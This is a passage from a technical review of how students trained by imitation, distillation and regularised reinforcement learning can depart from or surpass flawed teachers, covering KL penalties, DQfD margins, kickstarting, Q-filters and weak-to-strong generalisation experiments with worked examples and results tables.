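where the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this by adding a multiplier λ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

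R(y) − β( ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Rearranging shows that ln π(y) equals ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant. The best policy is therefore

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( R(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp( R(y)/β ).

The optimal policy π* multiplies the teacher's probability for each action by a factor that grows with the action's reward, and Z makes the results add up to 1. Any other policy π falls short of this optimum by exactly β KL(π‖π*), as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows. In tasks with many steps, the same formula holds at each step if the action's long-run value replaces its immediate reward, according to *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to control theory in the 2000s and adds that language-model researchers largely rediscovered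 it.

Suppose action A earns a reward of 0.7 and action B earns 1.0, and a teacher picks A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. The table shows how often the best policy picks B when the objective includes a penalty for departing from this teacher, and when it instead includes an entropy bonus of the same weight.

| Weight β | B's share with the teacher penalty | B's share with the entropy bonus |
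|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 99.8% |

If the teacher never picks B, its share under the teacher penalty is zero at every weight, because any multiple of zero is zero.

The entropy bonus looks better here only because there are no bad actions. If we add 1,000 actions with no reward, a bonus with a weight of 0.3 gives them 96% of the probability and leaves B with 3%. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them useless at any given point. This helps explain why the plain entropy bonuses that Qu and colleagues and the CurioSFT team tried helped so little. A teacher penalty avoids this problem because the teacher rarely picks useless actions.

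### Why training may miss the optimum

The formula describes the best policy, but training may not reach it. In the version of the maze where the shortcut needs five right turns in a row, the cloned student makes each turn with probability 0.01. With that clone as the reference and a weight of 0.5, the best policy takes the shortcut about 73% of the time, because the extra 12 points multiply its odds by e²⁴, or about 26 billion. But the student would need around ten billion attempts to take the shortcut even once, so in practice it would not find the route, even though the penalty allows it.

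*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) has a similar gap in its argument. It proves that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, the best policy does too, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few actions. But the theorem allows a probability of one in a billion, and in practice the student will never try an action that unlikely.

Training can also make a student lose some of the teacher's variety. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π₀), is large when the student does something the teacher wouldn't, but small when it stops doing something the teacher does. If a teacher uses two methods equally often, a student that keeps only one has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the teacher, which at a weight of 0.1 reduces the reward by only 0.07. Some language models collapsed onto a few shortcuts during RL despite the penalty, which *ARMOR* (2026) attributes to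 this asymmetry.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar collapse in very simple language models, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. From all eight random starting models, training under a KL penalty made nearly every output valid but drove entropy towards zero and moved the model away from its target distribution. Models of the same kind could have come much closer to the target. The formula assumes the student can represent any distribution, which a limited network can't.

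### A margin that stays fixed

DQfD, a method that Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, holds the student to its teacher through its estimates of value. The student learns a number Q(s, a), the total reward it expects after taking action a in situation s, and usually takes the action with the highest number. On demonstration data, training adds the loss

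maxₐ [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E),

where a_E is the teacher's action and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss reaches zero only when the teacher's action scores at least 0.8 higher than any alternative.

The margin loss keeps down the values of untried actions, which the network could otherwise set absurdly high because the demonstrations contain no evidence about them. But Hester and colleagues keep the demonstrations in the training data permanently and continue to apply the margin loss to them. At the fork, the true values are 10 for left and 22 for right, so the loss is 12.8 even when the network's estimates are correct. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) object in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* that such a loss can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator.

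Whether regularisation frees the student or binds it depends on how often the student tries something other than the demonstrated action. DQfD also fits each estimate to observed rewards through two squared errors. Suppose the estimates for left and right can change independently, and that training uses the demonstrated left turn k times for each right turn the student has made itself. The squared errors then balance the pull towards the demonstrated action when the estimate for left is 10.25 and the estimate for right is 22 − k/4. The student prefers the shortcut on the right if k is below 47 and the wall on the left if k is above 47. A student that turns right only through rare random moves could easily be above that threshold, while one that already turns right often will stay below it.

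Hester and colleagues' results are also mixed. They trained DQfD on 42 Atari games, using three to twelve human playthroughs of each. DQfD beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, while pure imitation did worse than the demonstrator in every game. In Road Runner, RL agents usually find a way to score that differs greatly from human play. DQfD beat the best demonstration there and matched an agent trained without demonstrations, so it had probably abandoned the human strategy. In the other 28 games, the margin may have limited DQfD, or the game may have been too hard. Hester and colleagues did not test removing the margin after the initial training.

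Holding the student closer to the teacher can even help. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter version of DQfD that penalises every action that scores too close to the teacher's, instead of only the highest-scoring one. In earlier block-building experiments, it did considerably better than DQfD. Those tasks had many possible actions and rare rewards, so the student had little chance of finding a good strategy without the teacher.

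### A teacher term that fades

Schmitt and colleagues let the teacher's influence end. In their method, *kickstarting*, the student acts for itself and trains on

RL loss + λ · ( −Σ π_T(a | s) ln π_S(a | s) ),

where π_T is the teacher's policy, π_S is the student's, and the weight λ falls to zero during training. Except for a constant, the added term is the KL divergence from teacher to student, the reverse of the direction in the formula for the best policy.

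The direction of the penalty matters when the teacher never takes the better action. This term penalises the student for neglecting what the teacher does, but not specifically for doing something new. Counting only the choice at the fork, a student that turns right with probability p gains 12p points and incurs a penalty of −λ ln(1 − p). With λ at 1, it does best by turning right 92% of the time, although the teacher never does. A penalty in the other direction would have kept the probability of turning right at zero.

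Schmitt and colleagues tested kickstarting on a suite of 30 three-dimensional tasks, including mazes, foraging and laser tag. The teacher was a small network that scored 39.7 on a scale where 100 is human performance, and the student was a larger network. The scores are averages for the three best agents in a population that trained together.

| Weight on the teacher term | After 1 billion frames | After 10 billion frames |
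|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

Students with a constant weight on the teacher penalty learned quickly, then stopped improving near their teacher's score, more than ten points below a student that never had a teacher. A student with the same teacher and a weight that faded over 2 billion frames finished well ahead of both. This is the clearest evidence that a teacher penalty can bind the student, because only the weight's schedule differed between the taught students.

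How fast the weight should fall is less certain. With a starting weight of 2, fading it over 1 billion frames gave 60.5 and fading it over 2 billion gave 51.5. Either the results are sensitive to the timing or they vary a good deal between runs, and Schmitt and colleagues report no repeats. Their automatic adjustment, in which weaker agents copied the settings of better ones, avoided the need to choose a schedule. In an experiment with a separate teacher for each task, this method quickly cut the weight of one teacher that had never learned its own task.

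Under a schedule, the teacher's influence doesn't depend on whether its advice is still useful. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead ties that influence to safety. In its simulated motorway, the teacher takes over a car when the danger exceeds a threshold, and its influence declines as the student drives more safely. Crashes fell by 75% and average speed rose by 6.9% compared with a student trained by RL under a safety constraint. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having a teacher from the benefit of reducing its influence.

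### Copying only what looks better

Nair and colleagues make the decision separately for each demonstrated action. Their student has one network that chooses actions and another, the *critic*, that estimates Q. The *Q-filter* applies the cloning loss only where the critic rates the teacher's action above the student's own:

loss = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) ].

The last factor is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the loss has no effect wherever the student appears to have found something better.

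The student learned to stack blocks with a simulated robot arm, using 100 demonstrations that a person had recorded in virtual reality. With a reward only for a complete stack, it succeeded 99% of the time with three blocks. Cloning and cloning followed by RL each succeeded 1% of the time. Without the filter, the student learned three-block stacking more slowly, but on longer tasks the filter gave mixed results. Nair and colleagues suggest that those tasks, which also rewarded each correctly placed block, relied less on demonstrations. They also did few runs, with two for the four-block and five-block tasks and one for the six-block task.

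Another of their tests shows that copying can free a student from its own habits. Without a cloning loss, the student in the four-block task learned to place one more block and then stop, because continuing might knock over the blocks that were already earning reward. The cloning loss pushed it to continue. Here the teacher had the more ambitious strategy and the student had the safe one, the reverse of the maze.

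In the maze, the Q-filter would do little at first. A student that always turns left already matches the demonstrations at the fork, so the cloning loss there is zero with or without the filter. The filter can stop the loss from pulling the student back to the left only after the student has tried turning right and the critic has learned the value of doing so.

A poorly trained critic can also make the wrong choice. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, replace the yes-or-no filter with a weight based on ten critics. One version of their method, SPReD, uses the probability that the teacher's action is better:

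w = Φ( (Q̄_T − Q̄_S) / √(σ_T² + σ_S²) ).

Q̄_T and Q̄_S are the averages of the critics' estimates for the teacher's and student's actions, σ_T and σ_S measure the spread of those estimates, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the teacher's average is 1 higher than the student's and both spreads are 1, the weight is 0.76. If it is 1 lower, the weight is 0.24, where the Q-filter would give 0. The other version, SPReD-E, uses exp(A/b) − 1, limited to between 0 and 1, where A is the teacher's average minus the student's and b grows with the spread of the estimates, so the weight is 0 whenever the teacher's average is lower.

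The table gives average success rates over five runs, after 10 million steps for the stacking tasks and 1 million for the others.

| Task | No demonstrations | Q-filter | Q-filter with ten critics | SPReD-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a block | 0.080 | 0.608 | 0.688 | 0.888 |
| Stack two blocks | 0.008 | 0.048 | 0.144 | 0.920 |
| Stack three blocks | 0.000 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.384 |
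| Turn a block in a robot hand | 0.072 | 0.760 | 0.856 | 0.832 |

The largest gain came in stacking two blocks, where every demonstration succeeded. SPReD-E had no bad teacher to reject there, so it must have copied a good one more effectively. Picking and placing and a pushing task give better evidence that it surpassed its teacher. It succeeded 88.8% and 98.4% of the time on these, while no set of demonstrations outside the stacking tasks succeeded more than 86% of the time.

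Zhu and colleagues also tested a very poor teacher by mixing one expert run with 99 random ones. The ordinary Q-filter then did worse than RL with no demonstrations, while SPReD performed about as well as it had with good demonstrations. They prove that SPReD's weight on inferior actions falls to zero as training goes on. But they assume that the value estimates converge on those of the best policy, so the proof doesn't show that a student tied to its teacher will find that policy. They also found that demonstrations sometimes slowed the later stages of learning in tasks that need great dexterity.

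Language-model researchers have developed a close relative of the Q-filter. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, multiply each teacher token's weight in on-policy distillation by its *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the reward to expect if the student takes the teacher's token and then continues by itself, and V is the reward to expect if it chooses for itself from the start. A teacher's good token can have a negative advantage if the student can't complete the solution that it begins. The method estimates all this from the student's ordinary attempts and their final rewards.

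At the fork, an undecided student can expect 16 points, so the teacher's left turn has an advantage of −6 and training moves the student away from it. For a student that already turns left 99% of the time, the advantage is only −0.12, so the student that copies the teacher most closely gets the weakest correction.

With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, ordinary on-policy distillation improved quickly in mathematics and then levelled off. The weighted version kept improving, and finished 2.4 points ahead of the other methods on the 2024 AIME and 3.3 points ahead on another competition test. Results in programming were mixed, and ordinary distillation was ahead on one test. *Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives reward even more control. Reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher affects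 only how far the token's probability can move.

### More demonstrations in the mixture

The share of demonstration data in training can also act as a teacher penalty. In *Efficiently Training On-Policy Actor-Critic Networks in Robotic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained simulated walking robots by RL and gave extra weight to actions that resembled a trained agent's demonstrations. They normally used 20% of the demonstration data and dropped it after a number of rounds. When they raised the share to 40% for a four-legged and a one-legged robot, both learned faster at first, but then got stuck on inferior strategies, and their scores swung widely.

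Chen and colleagues blame the excess of demonstrations. But they also used the demonstrations throughout training, so the cause could have been the larger share, the longer exposure or both. The longer exposure is a plausible cause because Schmitt and colleagues' students also learned fast and then stalled when the teacher's influence never ended.

Theory points the other way and recommends a stronger penalty as demonstrations accumulate. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a student that first clones its teacher and then learns by RL with a KL penalty for leaving the clone. For simple classes of tasks, the number of practice runs it needs is proportional to

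1 / (N ε²),

where N is the number of demonstrations and ε is how close to the best policy the student must get. Ten times as many demonstrations reduce the practice needed by a factor of ten.

The guarantee depends on how good the teacher is, because the teacher's policy is one of those the student could adopt. Under the penalty, that policy would score its usual reward minus β·D, where D is the KL divergence from teacher to clone. If RL finishes within e of the best penalised score, then

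student's shortfall ≤ teacher's shortfall + e + β·D,

with each shortfall measured from the best possible policy. The saving in practice therefore requires a teacher within ε/2 of the best. The wall-walking teacher is 12 points short, so the theorem promises only that its student will come within 24 points of a policy that earns 22.

The method's other parts would also bind the student more closely to the teacher in the maze as demonstrations accumulate. To avoid zero probabilities, the clone adds one imaginary example of every action to its counts. After 98 recorded left turns at a fork with two branches, it turns right with probability 1/100. After 998, the probability is 1/1,000. The recommended penalty weight also rises in proportion to the number of demonstrations. These choices are sensible for a nearly perfect teacher, which is the case the theorem covers, but a large number of demonstrations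 is not evidence that a consistent teacher is a good one.

### Generic regularisers in imitation

A student that learns only from demonstrations has no reward to lead it away from the teacher, so generic regularisers can do less for it. They can still help it respond sensibly to situations slightly different from those in the recordings. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025), for example, limits how sharply a cloned policy's action can change with its observation, to protect it against sensor noise.

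Limiting the overall size of a policy's responses can also weaken responses the student needs. Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, compared plain cloning with penalties that impose such a limit. In simulation, these penalties often made the student worse. A robot that has to close a coffee machine should ignore a nearby banana but must respond if the machine moves, and the penalties weaken its response to both.

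Christie and colleagues' alternative, InneR, compares the policy's responses in neighbouring situations. Suppose that in one situation, moving the machine by 1 cm shifts the arm by 1 cm, and moving the banana by 1 cm shifts it by 0.1 cm. In a neighbouring situation, the response to the machine is the same, but the response to the banana is −0.1 cm. If J is the list of responses in one situation, InneR averages the matrices JᵀJ over both:

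average of JᵀJ = ( 1, 0 ; 0, 0.01 ).

The eigenvalue of 1 corresponds to the machine and the eigenvalue of 0.01 to the banana. InneR penalises the smallest eigenvalue, here 0.01, which removes the inconsistent response to the banana without changing the response to the machine. In a full-sized problem, it first groups situations with similar responses, so that what matters can change during a task. On a real robot arm performing three tasks, InneR raised a policy's average success rate from 18% to 57% without more demonstrations.

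These robots received the positions of objects as numbers, so the result may not carry over to robots that learn from camera images. The method also depends on irrelevant responses being inconsistent. A driving policy that always brakes for the dashboard light responds to it the same way everywhere, so InneR would leave both that mistake and a consistent left turn in place.

Noise in the demonstrations can widen the range of situations a student learns from, but it can also hide what the teacher was doing. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* gives an example in which the teacher moves an object back to zero at every step while random noise keeps displacing it. A student can match every action in these noisy runs and still drift when the noise is gone. A single clean run is enough to distinguish that student from the teacher,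 so the demonstrations should include both noisy and clean runs.

Randomness in the teacher's choices may also help. *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that varying the teacher's actions in the same situation lowers the upper bound on how much worse a student does in new situations than in training. It therefore recommends adding controlled variation to the actions in robot demonstrations. The bound is theoretical, and the actual gap may be well below it. Variation could also help a student that goes on to RL, because an occasional right turn in the recordings would give the clone some probability of taking the shortcut, which RL could then increase even with a KL penalty.

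### When each kind helps

A teacher penalty is most useful when the student would seldom find any reward alone and the teacher's strategy is close to the best. When the teacher may be inferior, the penalty should weaken during training. Fading the penalty's weight is simplest and doesn't require good estimates of each action's value, but it also gives up advice that is still useful. The Q-filter and its successors can keep the good advice if the student tries the alternatives often enough to learn their value. If the penalty is constant, its weight has to be small compared with the reward the student would gain by departing from the teacher's strategy. The right weight may also differ between teacher-student pairs, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found with language models.

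Generic regularisers are better suited to a student that has picked up accidental details of its demonstrations, and they work best when they can separate those details from what the student must respond to. An entropy bonus can also keep a better action likely enough to be sampled during RL, provided most of the added probability doesn't go to useless actions. None of these methods provides evidence that a better strategy exists.

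All this assumes that the reward measures everything that matters. If it leaves something out, engineers may have reason to keep a penalty for departing from the teacher as a safeguard, even if it lowers the student's score.

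## Whether a student can surpass a flawed teacher without exploring

Agents such as R2D3, which combines demonstrations with RL, have outperformed their demonstrators through trial and error. If students can do the same through supervised learning alone, exploration isn't always needed. A student might manage this even though the cloning loss is lowest for an exact copy of the teacher, because it often learns from many teachers, or from one that errs irregularly, and may not reproduce every error.

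### Averaging out errors

Suppose three teachers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

A student that clones all three teachers can match the majority vote's 78.4% accuracy if it always gives its most probable answer. Where two of the three teachers are right, it learns to give the correct answer a probability of 2/3, so it always chooses that answer. If it instead samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 70% of the time, the same as a single teacher.

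Lowering the sampling temperature moves a student from the first behaviour towards the second. A probability of 2/3 becomes 0.8 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.999 at 0.1. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that when all the teachers answer the same mix of questions, a student cannot beat the best of them by sampling at a temperature of 1, but can sometimes do so at a low temperature. A student can even beat a single teacher this way, if the teacher usually acts well and otherwise acts at random. This may explain how the student in CardMaze learned without reward to make five correct picks in a row, which its teacher never managed.

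Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training 50-million-parameter networks to predict the next move in games from Lichess, an online chess server. The networks received only the written moves, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network trained on games by players up to a set rating, then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

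Most of the improvement came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position and by more than 5 in some. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' errors are less varied, and they found less variety in the moves those players chose in common positions. A network of this size that isn't given the board position may also be unable to play much above 1500, whatever it is trained on.

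Averaging fails when teachers share their errors or are usually wrong. If the three teachers always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right 70% of the time, no better than a single teacher. If each were independently right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 35% of the time. In the maze, if 99 teachers turn left and one turns right because it has found the shortcut, the student has a 1% chance of turning right, which a low temperature removes. Lowering the temperature to suppress random errors can therefore also suppress a rare good strategy that later RL might have reinforced. Zhang and colleagues say that their result offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

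### Combining what different teachers know

A student can sometimes learn the correct answer even when most of its teachers are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who each knew some of a set of invented facts and were wrong about the rest. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, a small language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts agreed on each right answer, while the wrong answers were scattered.

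Experts who share misconceptions can also teach a student well, if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right about their own subject and wrong about the other's, and 80% of what each writes is about their own. Then 80% of the text on either subject is right. A student that copies these proportions is right 80% of the time across both subjects, even at a temperature of 1, while each teacher is right only half the time. In the experiments, models trained on enough such experts came close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

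A harder test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know which town a person comes from, and another which country the town is in. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the separate facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts could have known. On two-step questions that required combining different experts' knowledge, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple guessing from which words occur together. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it scored over 60%.

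A student could in principle combine routes in the same way. If one teacher showed it the first half of the shortcut and another showed it the second, the student might join them without ever having seen the whole, but it would need to have seen both halves. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover discovering new skills.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

A student may also surpass a single teacher because it is the more capable model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their experiment had three steps:

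1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples. This was the weak teacher.
2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. This was the strong student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best the student could do.

Their measure, the *performance gap recovered*, compares the three accuracies:

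PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

For example, Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2 to teach the much larger Qwen-14B to judge answers to science questions. The teacher scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%, so

PGR = (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7) = 0.46.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, and students beat their teachers in almost every setting. The largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Students recovered only about 10% of it when predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, and almost none on chess puzzles with the smallest teachers.

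Averaging is again part of the explanation. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 11, and three teachers trained on different samples estimate it at 10, 12 and 14. Their average squared error is (1 + 1 + 9)/3, or 3.67. A student that learned the average of their estimates would answer 12, with a squared error of 1. The improvement of 2.67 equals the student's average squared disagreement with the teachers, (4 + 0 + 4)/3.

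Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, extend this to other measures of error:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement + ε,

where each quantity is an average over possible teachers and students. The remainder ε vanishes if the student matches the average of the teachers that could have produced it. The student trains on only one teacher's labels, but it may come close to this average if it fails to learn that teacher's peculiarities. The error that all the teachers share, here 1, remains.

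### When to stop training

With enough training, a student can also learn its teacher's peculiarities. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. Since no example had been repeated, the student was probably learning the teacher's systematic mistakes. Its answers also agreed with the teacher's more often than the teacher was right.

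Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks. But Burns and colleagues needed correct labels to find that moment, and the student is supposed to learn without them. When they chose the stopping point with the teacher's labels instead, they lost 10 of the 15 points on the language tasks.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed when early stopping is needed. Its artificial images contained an easy feature, a hard feature or both, along with random noise. The weak teacher could learn only the easy feature, so it guessed on images that had only the hard one. It used the easy feature to correctly label images that had both, and a stronger student could learn the hard feature from those images. For example, a teacher that recognises dogs only by their faces can teach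 a student to recognise tails by labelling images of whole dogs.

In one simulation, the teacher was right 85% of the time, and the result depended on how many images it labelled:

- With 75 images, the student matched every label, including the wrong ones, and did about as well as its teacher on new images.
- With 2,000, it again matched every label but surpassed its teacher.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training, while still disagreeing with the wrong labels. Further training made it match more of these labels, and its accuracy on new images fell.

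With 2,000 images, the student could fit the wrong labels by memorising the noise in individual images, without losing the general rule. With 20,000, it learned the rule first. After that, the correct labels had little effect on training, so the wrong ones dominated and weakened the rule. Oh and colleagues prove that the early success occurs, but they only observe the later decline and explain it informally. A test with altered pictures of handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. The student scored 1.4 points below its teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points above it with 1,000 and only 0.7 above it with 2,500, though results varied considerably between runs.

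Early stopping therefore matters most when the teacher has labelled a lot of data, which is also when labels are easiest to obtain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels. It adds that the teacher's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy both limit the student.

### Letting the student disagree

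Burns and colleagues also tried an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on its own answers. The target for each example is

(1 − α) · (teacher's probability) + α · (student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1),

with α usually 0.5. Suppose the student gives a statement a 0.9 probability of being true and the teacher gives it 0.4. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.4 and so change its answer. The new target is 0.7, which makes the student less certain but leaves its answer the same.

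For the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the student less likely to copy the teacher's mistakes and cut the benefit of stopping training at the best time from 15 points to about 5. When the student was not much stronger than the teacher, it helped less or was slightly harmful.

The confidence loss pushes the student towards certainty, the opposite of what an entropy bonus does. This can help a student that already tends towards the right answer, but one that has to find a new action needs to keep its probability spread over several actions.

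Later results confirm that the loss depends on what the student has already learned. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that Lang and colleagues reported with GPT-2 as the teacher and Qwen-14B as the student. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA contains questions that require common sense.

| Model | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
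| Teacher | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Student, ordinary fine-tuning | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Student, confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
| Student, selective method | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student worse than its teacher. With a better teacher, which scored 78.9%, the same loss raised the student's accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5%.

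The selective method trains the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The method did better than the confidence loss in all three tests, but it needs correct labels from another set of questions to train the predictor. On BoolQ, it recovered only 15% of the gap.

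### Choosing which teachers to trust

Weak teachers become less reliable on unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) used AlexNet, an old image classifier trained on clear photographs, to label distorted ones for a stronger student model. The student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion.

One remedy, RAVEN, trains several weak teachers and lets the student learn how much weight to give each. Because a poorly trained student might favour the teacher most like it, training begins with equal weights and only the examples on which all the teachers agree. On three sets of unfamiliar images, single teachers averaged 45.6% accuracy and their students 46.8%. Students of three equally weighted teachers averaged 49.7%, and those trained with RAVEN 51.5%. The student usually gave the most weight to the best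 teacher, without seeing any correct labels. The same strong student model trained on correct labels reached 81.2%, so most of the gap between the weak teachers and that model remained.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) select individual labels instead. They train a small network that uses the teacher's internal activity as it finishes an answer to predict whether the answer is correct. The network learns from one set of questions with known answers, then scores the teacher's labels on other sets. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

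| Teacher and its accuracy | Student | Before training | Randomly chosen weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, 43.1 | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 52.6 | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Across eight teacher-student pairs, trusted labels were statistically as good as correct ones in five cases and better in one. Much of this is due to how the labels were selected. In one evaluation, 98% of the selected labels were right, although the teacher answered only about half the questions correctly, so the student seldom had to overcome a mistake.

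The method also raised scores in competition mathematics, with a teacher that solved only about 4% of the problems. But those students trained with RL, so the result doesn't show that they could have improved without exploring. Trust scores carried over to new questions of the same type, but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

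A teacher's accuracy is also an imperfect guide to its value. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show this for students that learn by a linear rule. Such a student can copy some kinds of error and is unable to represent others. In the simplest case, with squared errors,

student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent.

In one example, two teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one teacher and 6 with the other. These figures would arise if the student had an error of 2 even with correct labels, and each teacher's error consisted of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. The student's error is then 3 if it can represent only the smaller part, and 6 if it can represent only the larger. Choosing teachers by their accuracy can therefore rule out one whose large errors the student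 would not have copied.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled examples are not always enough to identify the more useful teacher. They describe two situations that look identical without correct labels but differ in which teacher is more useful. RAVEN's success in finding good teachers must therefore depend on favourable conditions. A few correct labels can resolve the question, and the number needed depends on how many comparisons between teachers remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. These results concern linear learners, and a fully fine-tuned language model may behave differently.

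### Whether the student knew the answers already

The main objection to weak-to-strong results is that the student may only be recovering knowledge from its pretraining. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results too optimistic. They describe the teacher's job as drawing out what the student already knows. They also found that the largest models could do many of the tasks when given five correct examples in the prompt.

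The results with trusted labels strengthen the objection. The OLMo2-13B student scored 73.8% before any training, compared with its teacher's 43.1%. By the usual formula, the untrained student had already recovered 81% of the gap, and training on randomly chosen weak labels raised this only to 83%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score. By that measure, the random labels recovered 12% of the possible gain and the trusted labels 96%.

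Burns and colleagues also used AlexNet as the teacher for DINO, a model that had learned from images alone, and the student did much better than its teacher. When Jeon and colleagues repeated this on ordinary photographs, the teacher scored 54.9% and the student 66.8%. Memorized answers can't explain this gain, because DINO had never seen a label before. But it had already learned to distinguish many kinds of picture, so the teacher's labels may mainly have supplied names for them.

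Students without any relevant knowledge can also surpass their teachers. Those in Oh and colleagues' simulation started from random weights, and the facts in Abreu and colleagues' experiments were fictional. These students got their better answers from what their teachers collectively wrote or from features that happened to accompany the teachers' correct labels. The objection is strong for large language models on familiar tasks, but it doesn't apply to every student that beats its teacher.

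A direct test would compare familiar rules with arbitrary ones. Researchers could invent objects and randomly choose a rule for sorting them, so the rule could not appear in the pretraining data. They would train weak teachers to be equally accurate on both kinds of rules and to make similar kinds of mistakes. One group of students would be pretrained, and another would have the same design but start from random weights. Before giving the pretrained students the teacher's labels, the researchers would measure how well they could do with a handful of correct ones.

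If the pretrained students beat their teachers only on familiar rules, they were mostly recovering what they already knew. Beating them on arbitrary rules too would mean the students had learned something from the flawed labels that neither they nor their teachers had known. Another set of examples, where every teacher made the same mistake, would be most like the fork in the maze. A student without relevant prior knowledge would have no reason to prefer the right answer on those examples unless other examples pointed to it or the student could try the alternative and see the reward.

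## Whether a student should be free to depart from its teacher

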